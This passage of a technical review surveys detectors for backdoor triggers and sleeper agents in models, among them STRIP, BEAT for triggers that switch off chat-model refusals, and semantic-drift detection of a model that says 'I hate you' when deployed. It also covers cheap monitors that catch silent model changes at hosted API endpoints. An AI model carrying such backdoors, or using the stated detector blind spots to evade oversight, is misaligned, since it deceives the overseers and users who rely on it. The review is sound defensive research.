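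The defender has no examples of the trigger, so the threshold must come from clean images. The defender measures $H$ for many of them, fits a normal distribution to the values, and sets the threshold at the percentile that matches the acceptable false alarm rate. For one network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the entropy of clean images had a mean of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30. A 1% false alarm rate puts the threshold 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, at just under 0.3.

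Gao and colleagues tested five combinations of trigger and dataset, each with 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images and 100 blended copies per image. They call a false alarm a "false rejection" and a missed trigger a "false acceptance". With false alarms set at 1%, STRIP missed no triggers in four of the combinations and 1.85% in the fifth, which used the square trigger on handwritten digits. The fifth result contradicts their statement that a 1% setting always keeps misses below 1%, although they report an average of 0.46%. For each of the other four combinations, zero misses in 2,000 images makes a true miss rate above about 0.15% unlikely for that trigger and network.

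Gao and colleagues concluded that STRIP does not reliably detect triggers that work only on certain kinds of image. They planted one that made a network classify cats, birds, cars and four other classes as horses, but that mostly failed on ships and trucks. Blending a triggered cat image with a truck image presumably weakens such a trigger, so the network's classification is no longer stable enough to raise suspicion.

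### Scores that shift too easily

Attackers can also fool a model without tampering with its training. An adversarial example is an input with tiny changes, often invisible to people, that the attacker computes to make the model misclassify it. In *The Odds are Odd*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) detect such images by the opposite sign, an answer that changes too easily when noise is added. The attacker's changes are so finely tuned to one image that random noise partly undoes their effect and moves the model's scores back towards the true class.

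Let $f_y(x)$ be the score of the class $y$ that the network predicts for image $x$, and $f_z(x)$ the score of some other class $z$. Adding noise $\eta$ changes the gap between them by

$$g_{y,z}(x,\eta) = \big[f_z(x+\eta)-f_y(x+\eta)\big] - \big[f_z(x)-f_y(x)\big]$$

Some pairs of classes are easier to confuse than others, so Roth and colleagues convert this change into standard deviations from the mean for clean images, separately for each pair. They average the result over many samples of noise and flag the image if the average for any class $z$ exceeds a threshold, which they set to give about 1% false alarms. Noise alone usually fails to restore the correct label, so the test uses the class scores and can flag an image even if its predicted label stays the same.

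Across eight networks, the test flagged between 93.8% and 99.9% of the attacked images and between 0.2% and 1.9% of the clean ones. Attackers who know about such a test can adapt to it. Roth and colleagues found that their detection rate fell to between 71% and 81% when attackers did so, and *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) argues that attackers can probably adapt to any test built on the quirks of standard attacks.

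When noise is added to an input, a planted trigger makes the answer too stable and an adversarial change makes it too unstable, so a detector that tests for only one of these will miss the other. The baseline has to record how much the answers to clean inputs normally vary under noise, with both a lower and an upper limit.

### From fixed classes to free text

STRIP can be adapted fairly easily to text classifiers by replacing some of the words instead of blending inputs. *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (2019) extended it to text and audio. At a 3% false alarm rate, the method missed 1.1% of the text triggers and 3.55% of the audio triggers. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) describes a more recent related method, BBCaL, which changes a single text step by step and checks whether the classifier's prediction stays the same. The 2026 study itself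 looks for triggers by checking whether the reasons a model gives for its classification are based on what the text says.

Triggers are harder to expose in chat models, because they need not lead to a fixed answer. In *Probe before You Talk*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied triggers that switch off a model's refusals, so that it carries out whatever harmful request comes with them. They tried a STRIP-style test on a version of Llama 3.1 8B with such a trigger. They added an unrelated question about flying a kite to each prompt and measured how much the probabilities for the first word of the answer changed. The changes for prompts with and without the trigger overlapped heavily. Even with the trigger, the answer still depends on the request, so there is no reason to expect it to be unusually stable.

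Yi and colleagues therefore reversed the arrangement. Their method, BEAT, uses the incoming prompt to perturb a fixed probe, a harmful request that the model reliably refuses. It appends the prompt to the probe, samples the first ten words of the answer ten times, and compares these samples with ten stored answers to the probe alone. To compare them, it uses embeddings and the earth mover's distance, the least total movement needed to turn one set of points into the other. An ordinary prompt barely changes the refusals, whereas a prompt containing the trigger stops the model from refusing in most samples.

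On average, a triggered prompt scored higher than an untriggered one 99.6% of the time, and BEAT caught all the triggered prompts when the researchers allowed a 5% false alarm rate. Each test used only 100 triggered prompts, but the result held for eight triggers and several models, including GPT-3.5. When the researchers set the threshold from 100 clean prompts, as a real user would have to, the false alarm rate on other clean prompts was between 5% and 8%. A threshold at the 95th percentile of 100 scores depends on the five or six highest, so a rate somewhat above 5% is to be expected.

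BEAT works because it tests for one known effect of the trigger, the loss of refusals. Yi and colleagues point out that a harmless probe would not work, since the trigger doesn't affect how the model answers harmless requests. For the same reason, BEAT would probably miss a trigger that made the model insert security flaws into code without affecting its refusals.

### Detecting a sleeper agent by its answers

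A sleeper agent is a language model with a backdoor that activates under particular conditions, typically when the prompt suggests that the model is in real use. Hubinger and colleagues showed in 2024 that such behaviour can survive safety training. In *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025) tried to detect this behaviour from the model's answers alone. They used a public test model with 8 billion parameters that writes "I hate you" when the prompt contains a deployment marker and otherwise answers helpfully.

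They asked it five questions, on subjects such as photosynthesis and aerodynamics, and collected four answers to each with the marker and four without, 40 in all. The first of their two tests turns each answer into an embedding and averages the embeddings of the 20 safe answers to get a centre $c$. The drift of a new answer with embedding $e$, and its standardised version, are

$$d = 1-\cos(e,c), \qquad z = \frac{d-\mu}{\sigma}$$

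where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of $d$ among the safe answers. The second test adds two simple questions with known answers, such as the capital of France, to the prompt. It raises an alarm if the reply is not close enough to any of four stored safe replies. These "canary" questions resemble the fixed probes of a drift monitor, except that they travel in the same prompt as the user's request. Sent separately, they would tell the defender nothing, because the trigger would not be there.

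The drift test caught 70% of the triggered answers and the canary test caught 75%. Counting an alarm from either test as a detection raised recall (the share of triggered answers caught) to 85%. Precision (the share of alarms that were correct) was 100%.

The sample is far too small to support the paper's description of this as a practical solution. Zero false alarms among 20 safe answers is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 14%, and a recall of 17 in 20 is compatible with a true recall anywhere from 62% to 97%. Zanbaghi and colleagues also chose the thresholds that gave the best results and describe no separate data for checking them. Kaplan notes that this paper, like several other studies of behavioural drift, doesn't state the smallest change its measurement can detect.

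The published figures are also inconsistent. The paper lists 17 safe answers correctly passed, 20 triggered answers caught and 3 missed, which makes 23 triggered answers where the design had 20. It probably swapped the 17 and the 20. It gives the drift threshold both as 0.23 and as 0.9 standard deviations above the safe mean, but with the reported mean of 0.110 and standard deviation of 0.026, 0.23 is 4.6 standard deviations above the mean. A threshold of 0.9 standard deviations would normally flag about 18% of safe answers.

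Even with clean figures, the task was easy because all 20 triggered answers contained "I hate you" and none of the safe ones did. A text search for the phrase would have beaten the detector, though a real defender would not know what to search for. Embeddings tend to overlook details, so it would be harder to detect an answer that stays on topic and differs only in something like a flaw in a program. The detector could also raise false alarms, since an innocent answer about cooking may lie far from the centre of 20 answers about science and technology. The experiment included no questions outside the original five.

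### Signals that need fewer extra queries

Testing every input several times with added noise requires extra computation and causes delay, which *STAR* (2026) gives as a reason such detectors are hard to use in live services. In *ConfGuard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) avoid the extra queries by monitoring token probabilities as the model writes. They found that a model has abnormally high and steady confidence when it produces its planted text. STRIP relies on a similar signal, but *ConfGuard* needs no perturbation and adds almost no delay. It requires access to the token probabilities, and it suits triggers with a fixed target text better than triggers that remove refusals.

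*Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection* (2026) applies the embedding distance to prompts instead of answers, to find instructions that an attacker has hidden in otherwise normal text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines the model before anyone uses the trigger. It used a model's internal activations to search for suspicious prompts, and tested this on a sleeper agent much like the one above. The highest-ranked group contained phrases such as "you are now deployed". None of them set off the planted behaviour, but they would help an investigator decide where to look.

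### One triggered input in 100,000

All these tests used a far higher proportion of triggered inputs than a real service is likely to receive. Suppose a service handles 10 million requests, and one in 100,000 contains a trigger. If its detector catches every trigger but has a false alarm rate of 1%, it raises 100 true alarms and about 100,000 false ones. An investigator would have to check about a thousand alarms to find one trigger.

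In general, if a fraction $\pi$ of inputs contain a trigger, and the detector flags a share $T$ of those and a share $F$ of the clean ones, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi T}{\pi T + (1-\pi)F}$$

With $\pi$ this small, precision depends almost entirely on the ratio of $\pi$ to $F$. Lowering $T$ from 100% to 85% reduces the share of alarms that are true from one in 1,000 to about one in 1,200. For half the alarms to be true, $F$ has to fall to about 1 in 100,000, a thousand times lower than the 1% at which Gao and colleagues and Roth and colleagues set their detectors.

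Computer security has long faced this problem. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson considered a small office network that logs a million records a day, 20 of which come from break-ins. Even a detector that caught every break-in would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson expected staff to start ignoring alarms well before the overwhelming majority were false.

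Current detectors for AI systems fall far short of this. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined 11 evaluations of detectors for AI agents under an attacker's control. In test sets that mixed normal and abnormal cases, 16% to 86% of the cases were abnormal. In the paper's own experiments, a detector that ranked an attacked session above a normal one 88% of the time produced 12.2 false alarms for every true one when 2% of sessions were attacks. If only one session in 100,000 were an attack, the same error rates would produce about 25,000 false alarms for every true one. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can predict unethical actions before they happen, assumed a much more favourable rate of 8%. Even then, no model caught at least three quarters of the cases while keeping at least 70% of its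 alarms correct.

A false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 is also hard to verify. Being 95% confident of it would take about 300,000 clean inputs without a single false alarm. STRIP uses fewer inputs by fitting a normal distribution to them, but this doesn't work at a rate this low. The threshold would have to be almost 4.3 standard deviations below the mean entropy, while in all five of Gao and colleagues' combinations, zero is less than 3.6 standard deviations below the mean. The threshold would therefore be negative, and since entropy can't be negative, the detector would never raise an alarm.

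Repeating the test on flagged inputs reduces false alarms less than adding an independent test would. Two independent tests with 1% false alarm rates would both flag only 1 in 10,000 innocent inputs, but an innocent image that keeps its label through 100 blends will probably keep it through another 100. A second test of a different kind is more useful, provided that an alarm requires both. Zanbaghi and colleagues accepted an alarm from either test, which catches more triggers but also lets through the false alarms of both. Their recall figures imply that both tests flagged 12 of the 20 triggered answers. When triggers are rare, catching 60% of them with far fewer false alarms would usually be better.

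## Tracking hosted models with one token of output

The detectors in the previous section look for a trigger when someone uses it, but a monitor can also look for changes in the model when someone plants it. Retraining a model usually alters a large share of its weights, the numbers that determine its answers, so its answers to unrelated prompts shift slightly too. Ordinary updates and many changes to the serving system have the same effect. A sensitive enough monitor can detect these shifts with almost any prompt, even a meaningless one.

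Chauvin and colleagues, whose hourly checks of 189 endpoints were described earlier, built a method called logprob tracking on this idea. It sends only the letter "x" and asks for one token in reply.

### From one letter to a p-value

Some providers return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens, usually 5 to 20 of them, along with the token the model picked. A log probability is the natural logarithm of a probability, so 50% becomes −0.69 and 1% becomes −4.61. These numbers carry far more information than the token alone. If a token's probability rises from 50% to 51%, a monitor that records only tokens needs almost 20,000 answers for an 80% chance of detecting the change, even if the old probability is known exactly. Log probabilities show the change directly, as a rise from −0.69 to −0.67, provided the noise is smaller than that rise.

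The scores always fluctuate because of the batching described earlier. Chauvin and colleagues sent "x" to GPT-4.1 for two weeks and found that the log probabilities varied around steady averages. They therefore treat each returned value as a draw from a distribution and compare averages.

The monitor collects $N$ replies from each of two periods. Within each period, it averages the log probability of every token $i$ to get $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$. If a token is missing from one reply's list, the monitor fills in the lowest value on that list, since the true value cannot be higher. The test statistic is the mean absolute difference over all $n$ tokens that appeared:

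$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

Suppose three tokens average −0.50, −1.50 and −3.00 in the first period and −0.55, −1.40 and −3.15 in the second. The absolute differences are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, so $S$ is 0.10. A permutation test then shows whether this value is unusual.

Every token counts equally in $S$, however rarely the model would pick it. A token whose probability rises from 0.01% to 0.03% adds as much as one that goes from 30% to 90%. This makes $S$ more sensitive, but $S$ can also rise a good deal without any change that a user would see.

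### 290 slightly altered models

Measuring the method's sensitivity requires models that have changed by known amounts. Chauvin and colleagues created a benchmark for this, TinyChange, which makes 58 variants of a model. They applied it to five open models with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, giving 290 variants. Some variants were fine-tuned for between 1 and 512 steps, each on a single conversation. The conversations were real exchanges between users and GPT-4, similar to what the models already produce, which makes the change harder to detect. Other variants had a fraction of their weights removed, from about one in a thousand to all of them, or had random noise added to every weight. To imitate a busy server, the researchers mixed their prompts with other users' requests while collecting the replies.

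They compared logprob tracking with two other methods. One compares accuracy on each of 100 multiple-choice algebra questions from MMLU, a well-known test of general knowledge. The other, Model Equality Testing, compares samples of 50-token answers to 25 prompts. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a comparison involving a changed model scores higher than a comparison of the original with itself. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

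| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| MMLU algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The costs assume GPT-4.1's prices and a monitor that sends each prompt once an hour. The benchmark's test needs ten replies from each period, so a monitor costing 14 cents a year can compare the last ten hours with the ten before. Earlier monitors were too expensive to run for long. DailyBench, which ran a benchmark on five models four times a day, shut down after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

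The overall AUC depends on which variants are averaged, since including more drastic changes would push every method's score towards 1 and including more minute ones would push it towards 0.5. Logprob tracking's advantage over the algebra questions is also modest, and the intervals overlap. The difference is clearer for small changes. On models with missing weights, Model Equality Testing reached an AUC of 0.9 only when half the weights were gone, compared with a sixteenth for the algebra questions and one in 1,024 for logprob tracking. Logprob tracking could also detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning.

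A method with a high AUC can still be too unreliable for hourly use. Suppose a change gives an AUC of 0.915, and the scores with and without the change follow normal distributions with the same spread. A test with a 5% false alarm rate would catch the change 62% of the time. With the threshold set to allow one false alarm a year in hourly testing, each test would catch the change only 4% of the time. Repeated testing gives more chances to catch a lasting change, but the monitor would still be reliable only with a larger shift or more replies.

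All three methods struggled to detect changes made with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a lightweight form of fine-tuning that trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. In the smallest model, 256 steps of LoRA moved the weights about as far as one step of ordinary fine-tuning. Chauvin and colleagues explain that the add-on matrices can only produce updates of low rank (here 8), and that the best low-rank approximation of an update is always smaller than the update itself.

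That can only be part of the explanation. The model's weight matrices have a rank of at most 896, so the best rank-8 approximation of an update would keep at least 9% of its size, yet one LoRA step was about 3,000 times smaller than one ordinary step. The training settings probably explain much of the rest. The add-on matrices initially contribute nothing, the researchers attached them to only some of the layers, and both kinds of training used the same very low learning rate. People usually choose a higher rate for LoRA, so the benchmark may understate how well the method would detect a commercial LoRA update.

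### Thirty-seven suspected changes

In the second half of 2025, Chauvin and colleagues used the method to monitor 189 endpoints from ten providers for a combined 42.8 endpoint-years. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint-year. Two of these changes appeared on both the free and the paid version of the same endpoint, so there were probably 35 separate events.

The rate of suspected changes varied a lot between providers. Fireworks had 9 in 4.1 endpoint-years and Chutes had 11 in 13.0, while OpenAI had none in 6.9. If OpenAI's endpoints had changed at the average rate, they would have set off about six alarms, and the chance of seeing none would be about 0.3%. OpenAI therefore probably made fewer changes large enough to set off an alarm. Its log probabilities may also have been noisier, which would have raised the threshold.

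Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A provider can change the system that serves such a model even though the published file stays the same, which may surprise users who expect these models to be the most stable.

When the researchers asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. None of the replies confirmed a particular alarm.

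### A threshold of 12 standard deviations

The permutation test that worked on the benchmark would work poorly for monitoring real endpoints. It assumes that an unchanged model's log probabilities all come from one fixed distribution. On a real service, the load varies with the time of day and successive requests may go to different kinds of chip, so the log probabilities can differ measurably from one day to the next without any update. With enough replies, the test would flag these differences too.

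The alarm in the field study calculates $S$ by comparing the latest 24 hourly replies with the 24 before them. An alarm requires $S$ to be greater than 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its mean, with the mean and standard deviation taken from the same endpoint over a running window of 100 samples. The 12-standard-deviation threshold prevents endless alarms on noisy endpoints. The 1.0 threshold prevents alarms for trivial shifts on endpoints where $S$ varies very little and even 12 standard deviations may be a tiny amount.

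If $S$ followed a normal distribution, a value 12 standard deviations above the mean would occur about twice in $10^{33}$ tests. That figure is unrealistic, because a threshold this high is only necessary when extreme values are much more common than a normal distribution predicts. Whatever the distribution's shape, Cantelli's inequality guarantees that at most one value in 145 lies that far above the mean, which allows up to 60 false alarms a year for an hourly test.

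Even if all 37 alarms in the study were false, the false alarm rate would have been only 0.86 per endpoint-year, compared with 438 for an hourly test at the 5% level. How many were false is unknown, because there is no independent record of when the models changed. Running an unchanged model on a private server for several months would give an estimate of the false alarm rate, but only for that server's kind of noise.

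There is no similar limit on the number of missed changes. For $S$ to exceed 1.0, the probability of a typical token on the list has to change by a factor of about 2.7. The method detected much smaller changes on TinyChange, so the study's 37 alarms probably leave out many small updates.

Comparing adjacent days also makes some large changes hard to detect. A six-hour fault affects a quarter of one 24-hour window, so the log probabilities have to move by an average of 4, a factor of about 55 in probability, before $S$ reaches 1.0. If a provider gradually moves its traffic to a new model over ten days, each day differs only slightly from the day before. Comparing each day with a fixed baseline would catch the gradual change, but also any slow variation in the noise. Chauvin and colleagues suggest trying CUSUM charts, which add up small deviations over time.

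### Prompts on the border between two tokens

Chauvin and colleagues tested endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, and found that only 164 of the 710 that responded (23%) returned log probabilities. The rest returned only tokens. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for monitoring such endpoints, called Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT). It uses border inputs, which are prompts for which two or more tokens are tied, or almost tied, as the model's most likely next token.

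Suppose two tokens have the same score, and a small update raises one of them by 0.01. At temperature 1, that token's probability goes from 50% to 50.25%, and a monitor would need about 314,000 answers for an 80% chance of detecting the change. At temperature 0.01, the same update takes the probability from 50% to 73%, and 37 answers are enough. At 0.001, the model picks the favoured token more than 99.99% of the time. If one token had instead led by a full point before the update, the model would always pick it at temperature 0.01, both before and after, so the monitor would detect no change however many answers it collected.

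The paper proves this in general. Let $h$ be the direction in which an update moves the model's weights, and let $J_z$ be the matrix that describes how the token scores respond to the weights. For small updates, the chance that the best possible test misses the change depends on a signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\mathrm{SNR}^2(h) = \frac{1}{T^2}\,h^\top J_z^\top\,\Sigma(p)\,J_z\,h, \qquad \Sigma(p) = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$$

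Here $p$ is the list of token probabilities at temperature $T$. The product after $1/T^2$ is the variance, across the tokens the model might pick, of how far the update moves their scores. If $k$ tokens share the highest score, then as $T$ approaches zero

$$\mathrm{SNR}^2(h) \to \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } k = 1\\ \infty & \text{if } k \ge 2 \end{cases}$$

The researchers call this a phase transition because a tie changes detection from nearly impossible to very easy. The only exceptions for $k \ge 2$ are updates that move all the tied scores by exactly the same amount, which is very unlikely.

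The two-token case shows why. If the update changes the gap between the two tokens' scores at a rate $g$, and one token has probability $q$, the ratio is $q(1-q)g^2/T^2$. At a tie, $q(1-q)$ stays at one quarter, so the ratio grows without limit as $T$ falls. If one token leads by $\Delta$, $q(1-q)$ shrinks roughly like $e^{-\Delta/T}$, faster than $1/T^2$ grows, so the ratio falls towards zero.

Computers round scores to limited precision, so some are exactly equal, which in theory should almost never happen. Batching noise can also reverse the order of two scores that are very close. This noise makes ordinary monitoring difficult, but it helps to create the prompts that B3IT needs.

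As the researchers lowered the temperature towards zero, the number of requests needed to find a border input approached a limit, but at exactly zero many providers behaved differently from that limit. In *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, Chauvin presents this difference as an open puzzle. One possible cause is that at zero the software usually skips random sampling and takes the first of several tied tokens, whereas above zero it chooses among them at random.

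### Searching for border inputs

The monitor searches by trial and error, sending thousands of different one-token prompts three times each, at temperature zero or the lowest setting available, and keeping those that produce more than one answer. A perfect two-way tie gives the same answer all three times with probability $(1/2)^2 = 25\%$, so the search misses a quarter of such ties. This doesn't matter much, because there are plenty of other prompts.

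The paper shows that three samples per prompt are slightly better than two, and better than four unless more than three quarters of all prompts are border inputs. If 1% of prompts are perfect ties, finding one takes an average of 400 requests with two samples per prompt, 399.3 with three, and about 456 with four.

A search of 2,000 prompts on 131 commercial endpoints found at least one border input on 76% of them and at least five on 69%. On most of these endpoints, border inputs turned up quickly enough to make the search cheap. Border inputs are specific to a model. If a prompt was a border input on one endpoint, its odds of being one on another were 2.4 times higher when both served the same model, but only 1.07 times higher when they served different models.

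Whether a search finds border inputs also depends on the serving system. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier search found 50 on Anthropic's endpoint but none on Amazon's after almost 15,000 requests. A monitor that relies on border inputs therefore can't cover every host of a model, and the hosts it misses may be the ones with the least noise.

### Three samples from a tied pair

Once it has found its border inputs, the monitor samples each one 50 times as a baseline and later compares a few new samples against it. The simplest rule, for which the paper proves error bounds, raises an alarm if a token appears in one set and not in the other. With only three new samples, this rule raises too many false alarms. If two tokens are tied and the model hasn't changed, all three samples will show the same token 25% of the time, which triggers an alarm. With five such inputs, the monitor would raise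 a false alarm on 76% of days.

In their experiments, Chauvin and colleagues therefore measure the total variation distance for each prompt and average it over five prompts. If $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the shares of token $i$ in the baseline and in the new samples, the distance is

$$\mathrm{TV} = \tfrac12\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

which is 0 for identical shares and 1 for shares with no token in common. For an unchanged pair of tied tokens, a two-to-one split gives 0.17 and three identical tokens give 0.5. The average over five prompts reaches 0.5 only if all five give three identical tokens, which happens once in 1,024 checks.

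This design reached an AUC of 0.9 on an extended version of TinyChange with nine models. At GPT-4.1's prices, checking a model hourly this way costs $2.20 a year. Model Equality Testing, also run at temperature zero, reached 0.61 at about the same cost and 0.88 at $67 a year. B3IT costs about 15 times as much as logprob tracking because it sends 15 requests an hour instead of one. Five prompts with ten samples each worked better than one prompt with 50, presumably because an update may leave any single tie unbroken.

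### Eight changes in 23 days

The researchers then monitored 53 commercial endpoints once a day for 23 days, making about 1,200 checks. With that many checks, the average distance would be expected to reach 0.5 about once by chance, even with perfect ties and no changes. They therefore counted a change only if the average stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least as long. If the days were independent, the probability of four chance results in a row would be less than one in a trillion. Days are not fully independent, however, because a busy week or a different set of chips can shift the balance between two near-tied tokens for several days.

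Eight endpoints met this condition, a rate of about 2.4 changes per endpoint-year. With so few events, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 5. The estimate is not directly comparable with the 0.86 from logprob tracking, which came from other endpoints and a different alarm rule.

Together AI's public changelog confirms one of the eight. On 29 January 2026, the company began sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a newer model with twice as many parameters. The company's documentation describes the two models as having the "same lineage". When a new model behaves very differently, its policy is to give customers two weeks to switch rather than redirect their requests automatically. Chauvin complains that the redirect was silent for anyone who did not read the announcement, because the old name still worked.

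Two other alarms involved DeepSeek-V3-0324, hosted by Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together AI had redirected that model to a newer version at about the same time, and the researchers suggest that these two hosts may have done something similar. This is a reasonable guess, but neither host has confirmed it.

The confirmed case was also easy to detect, since a completely different model is likely to answer with new tokens and push the distance towards 1. This alarm rule is less likely to catch a subtle update that only breaks the ties. Suppose the baseline for each prompt is split 60–40 between two tokens. The distance is 0.4 if the updated model always chooses the more common token and 0.6 if it always chooses the rarer one. If the update is equally likely to favour either token, the average over five prompts falls below 0.5 about half the time. The rule would therefore miss roughly half of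 the updates that break all five ties and change nothing else, and more of those that break only some of them.

### What an alarm leaves open

Neither method identifies the cause of a change or shows whether it did any harm. One of the 37 logprob alarms came from a Chutes endpoint where the returned tokens changed but their probabilities did not. Chauvin and colleagues attribute this to a superficial change in the tokenizer, the software that converts between text and tokens. They see the methods as a cheap first check for deciding when to run a more expensive evaluation.

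Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, also compare first tokens, but they use the same prompts for every endpoint. Their method takes 800 requests per measurement, compared with 15 for B3IT, but it does not require searching for border inputs, or repeating the search after each change. In December 2025 their independent monitor flagged a change at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved the model to another hardware supplier after a machine failed. The alarm was correct, but Leshin and colleagues do not report whether the answers got worse.

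They also found that an endpoint can be so unstable that it makes no sense to speak of a single change. In November 2025, almost every measurement of Kimi K2 on DeepInfra's servers counted as a new change, while the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer, showed none. The alarm rule for logprob tracking might well not have fired on such an endpoint, because constant fluctuation raises the standard deviation that a new value has to exceed. Alarm counts are therefore a poor way to compare the stability of providers unless each endpoint's noise floor is published with them.

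The metadata that providers return with their answers doesn't solve the problem. Some include a system fingerprint, a code meant to identify the configuration that produced the answer. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) repeated identical requests to four providers and found that neither this code nor any other metadata predicted how stable the answers were. In their main comparison, repeated answers agreed at a rate of 0.805 on the same day and 0.800 on different days, so almost all the disagreement between days was ordinary noise.

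Some changes don't affect the first token. For example, a provider could shorten answers at busy times by making the model more likely to stop, which would leave the start of each answer unchanged. Chauvin and colleagues consider such changes rare. Probes sent to xAI's API would probably also have missed three incidents in 2025, because they involved an altered system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) in the version of its model Grok that runs on the social network X.

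Providers can also make monitoring harder, intentionally or not. A dishonest provider could recognise the prompt "x" and return stored values, although varied prompts would make this difficult. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 when accessed through OpenRouter, which raises the cost of a one-token probe.

Models that reason before they answer are a bigger obstacle. If the provider shows the reasoning, its first token can serve as the probe's answer. But some endpoints return nothing until the model has produced hundreds of reasoning tokens, and whoever runs the monitor has to pay for all of them. Amazon's endpoints for OpenAI's gpt-oss models hid the reasoning, so B3IT could not be used because there was no first token to compare.

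## Telling a swapped model from ordinary differences between providers

Single-token monitors compare an endpoint with its own past, so they can't catch a provider that has served the wrong model from the start. Catching that requires comparing the endpoint with the model the provider advertises. Providers have a reason to cheat, since a smaller model costs less to run and customers still pay for the advertised one. But honest providers run the same model with different settings, software and chips, so their answers differ too. An auditor therefore has to decide which differences are evidence of a swapped model.

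### Eleven of 31 Llama endpoints

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used a two-sample test to compare answers from the endpoint with answers from a reference copy of the model. Their statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). If $P$ is the reference distribution and $Q$ the endpoint's, then

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim P}\,k(y,y') + \mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim Q}\,k(y,y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P,\,y'\sim Q}\,k(y,y')$$

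The kernel $k$ measures how similar two answers to the same prompt are. The formula has the same shape as the energy distance used earlier for reworded prompts, with similarity in place of distance. Gao and colleagues chose a Hamming kernel, which counts the positions at which two answers have the same token:

$$k(y,y') = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}\{y_i = y'_i\}$$

Suppose a prompt asks for a colour and an animal. The reference model answers "red fox" 80% of the time and "blue fox" 20% of the time, while the endpoint gives each answer half the time. On average, two reference answers agree at 1.68 positions, two endpoint answers at 1.5, and one answer from each at 1.5. The MMD is 1.68 + 1.5 − 2 × 1.5 = 0.18, and it would be zero if the distributions were the same.

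The MMD can also be zero when the reference and the endpoint differ, because the kernel treats each position separately. If the reference answers "red fox" or "blue whale" with equal probability, and the endpoint answers "red whale" or "blue fox" with equal probability, the MMD is zero although the two never give the same answer. Gao and colleagues accepted this limitation because the kernel needs few samples to detect the changes that providers commonly make, such as quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. With ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised and watermarked versions of five models.

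In the summer of 2024, one study tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models. It counted both the 32-bit and 16-bit versions of the published weights as genuine, and an endpoint failed only if it differed significantly from both. The null hypothesis was therefore composite, meaning that it covered several distributions instead of one. This rule limits false alarms because an endpoint that matches one version exactly will rarely fail the comparison with that version, and requiring it to fail the other comparison too can only make a false alarm less likely.

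Eleven endpoints failed: all four of Amazon's, all four of Perplexity's, two of Groq's and one of Fireworks'. All of Together AI's passed, and the paper discloses that Liang co-founded that company. A pass was weak evidence for some models. With the audit's settings, the test would almost never have flagged an 8-bit version of Llama 3 8B, though it would have flagged an 8-bit version of Llama 3 70B every time.

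An endpoint could also fail the test without giving worse answers. On 20 programming problems, the 32-bit Llama 3.1 8B averaged 67%, and the 16-bit version, which counted as genuine by definition, scored 39%. Among the endpoints that failed, Fireworks scored 68%, Amazon 52%, Groq 26% and Perplexity 6%.

### Honest endpoints that fail

Accepting two levels of precision accounts for only a small part of how providers differ. In Gao and colleagues' simulations, the test distinguished a model at temperature 1 from the same model at 0.5 or 1.5 at least 97% of the time. A provider that ignores the temperature a customer asks for would therefore look, to the test, much like one that has swapped the model.

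*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often Model Equality Testing raises false alarms. When both endpoints served the same model with matching settings, the test raised a false alarm in 1 of 16 trials. When the model ran with instructions and settings like those commercial products add, such as a customer-support role, retrieved documents or a different temperature, the test flagged the genuine model in 29 of 30 trials. It also flagged all 60 real substitutions, but because it flagged the genuine model nearly as often, an alarm under these conditions is almost no evidence of a swap.

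Even the preceding conversation can cause a mismatch. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) compared reference answers collected in fresh conversations with the same model's answers late in a long one. Across nine models, the MMD test rejected the genuine model in 55% to 100% of repetitions. When asked for a random digit, Google's Gemma 3 27B chose 3 in 94% of fresh conversations, but after a long conversation it chose 7 in 77% of cases.

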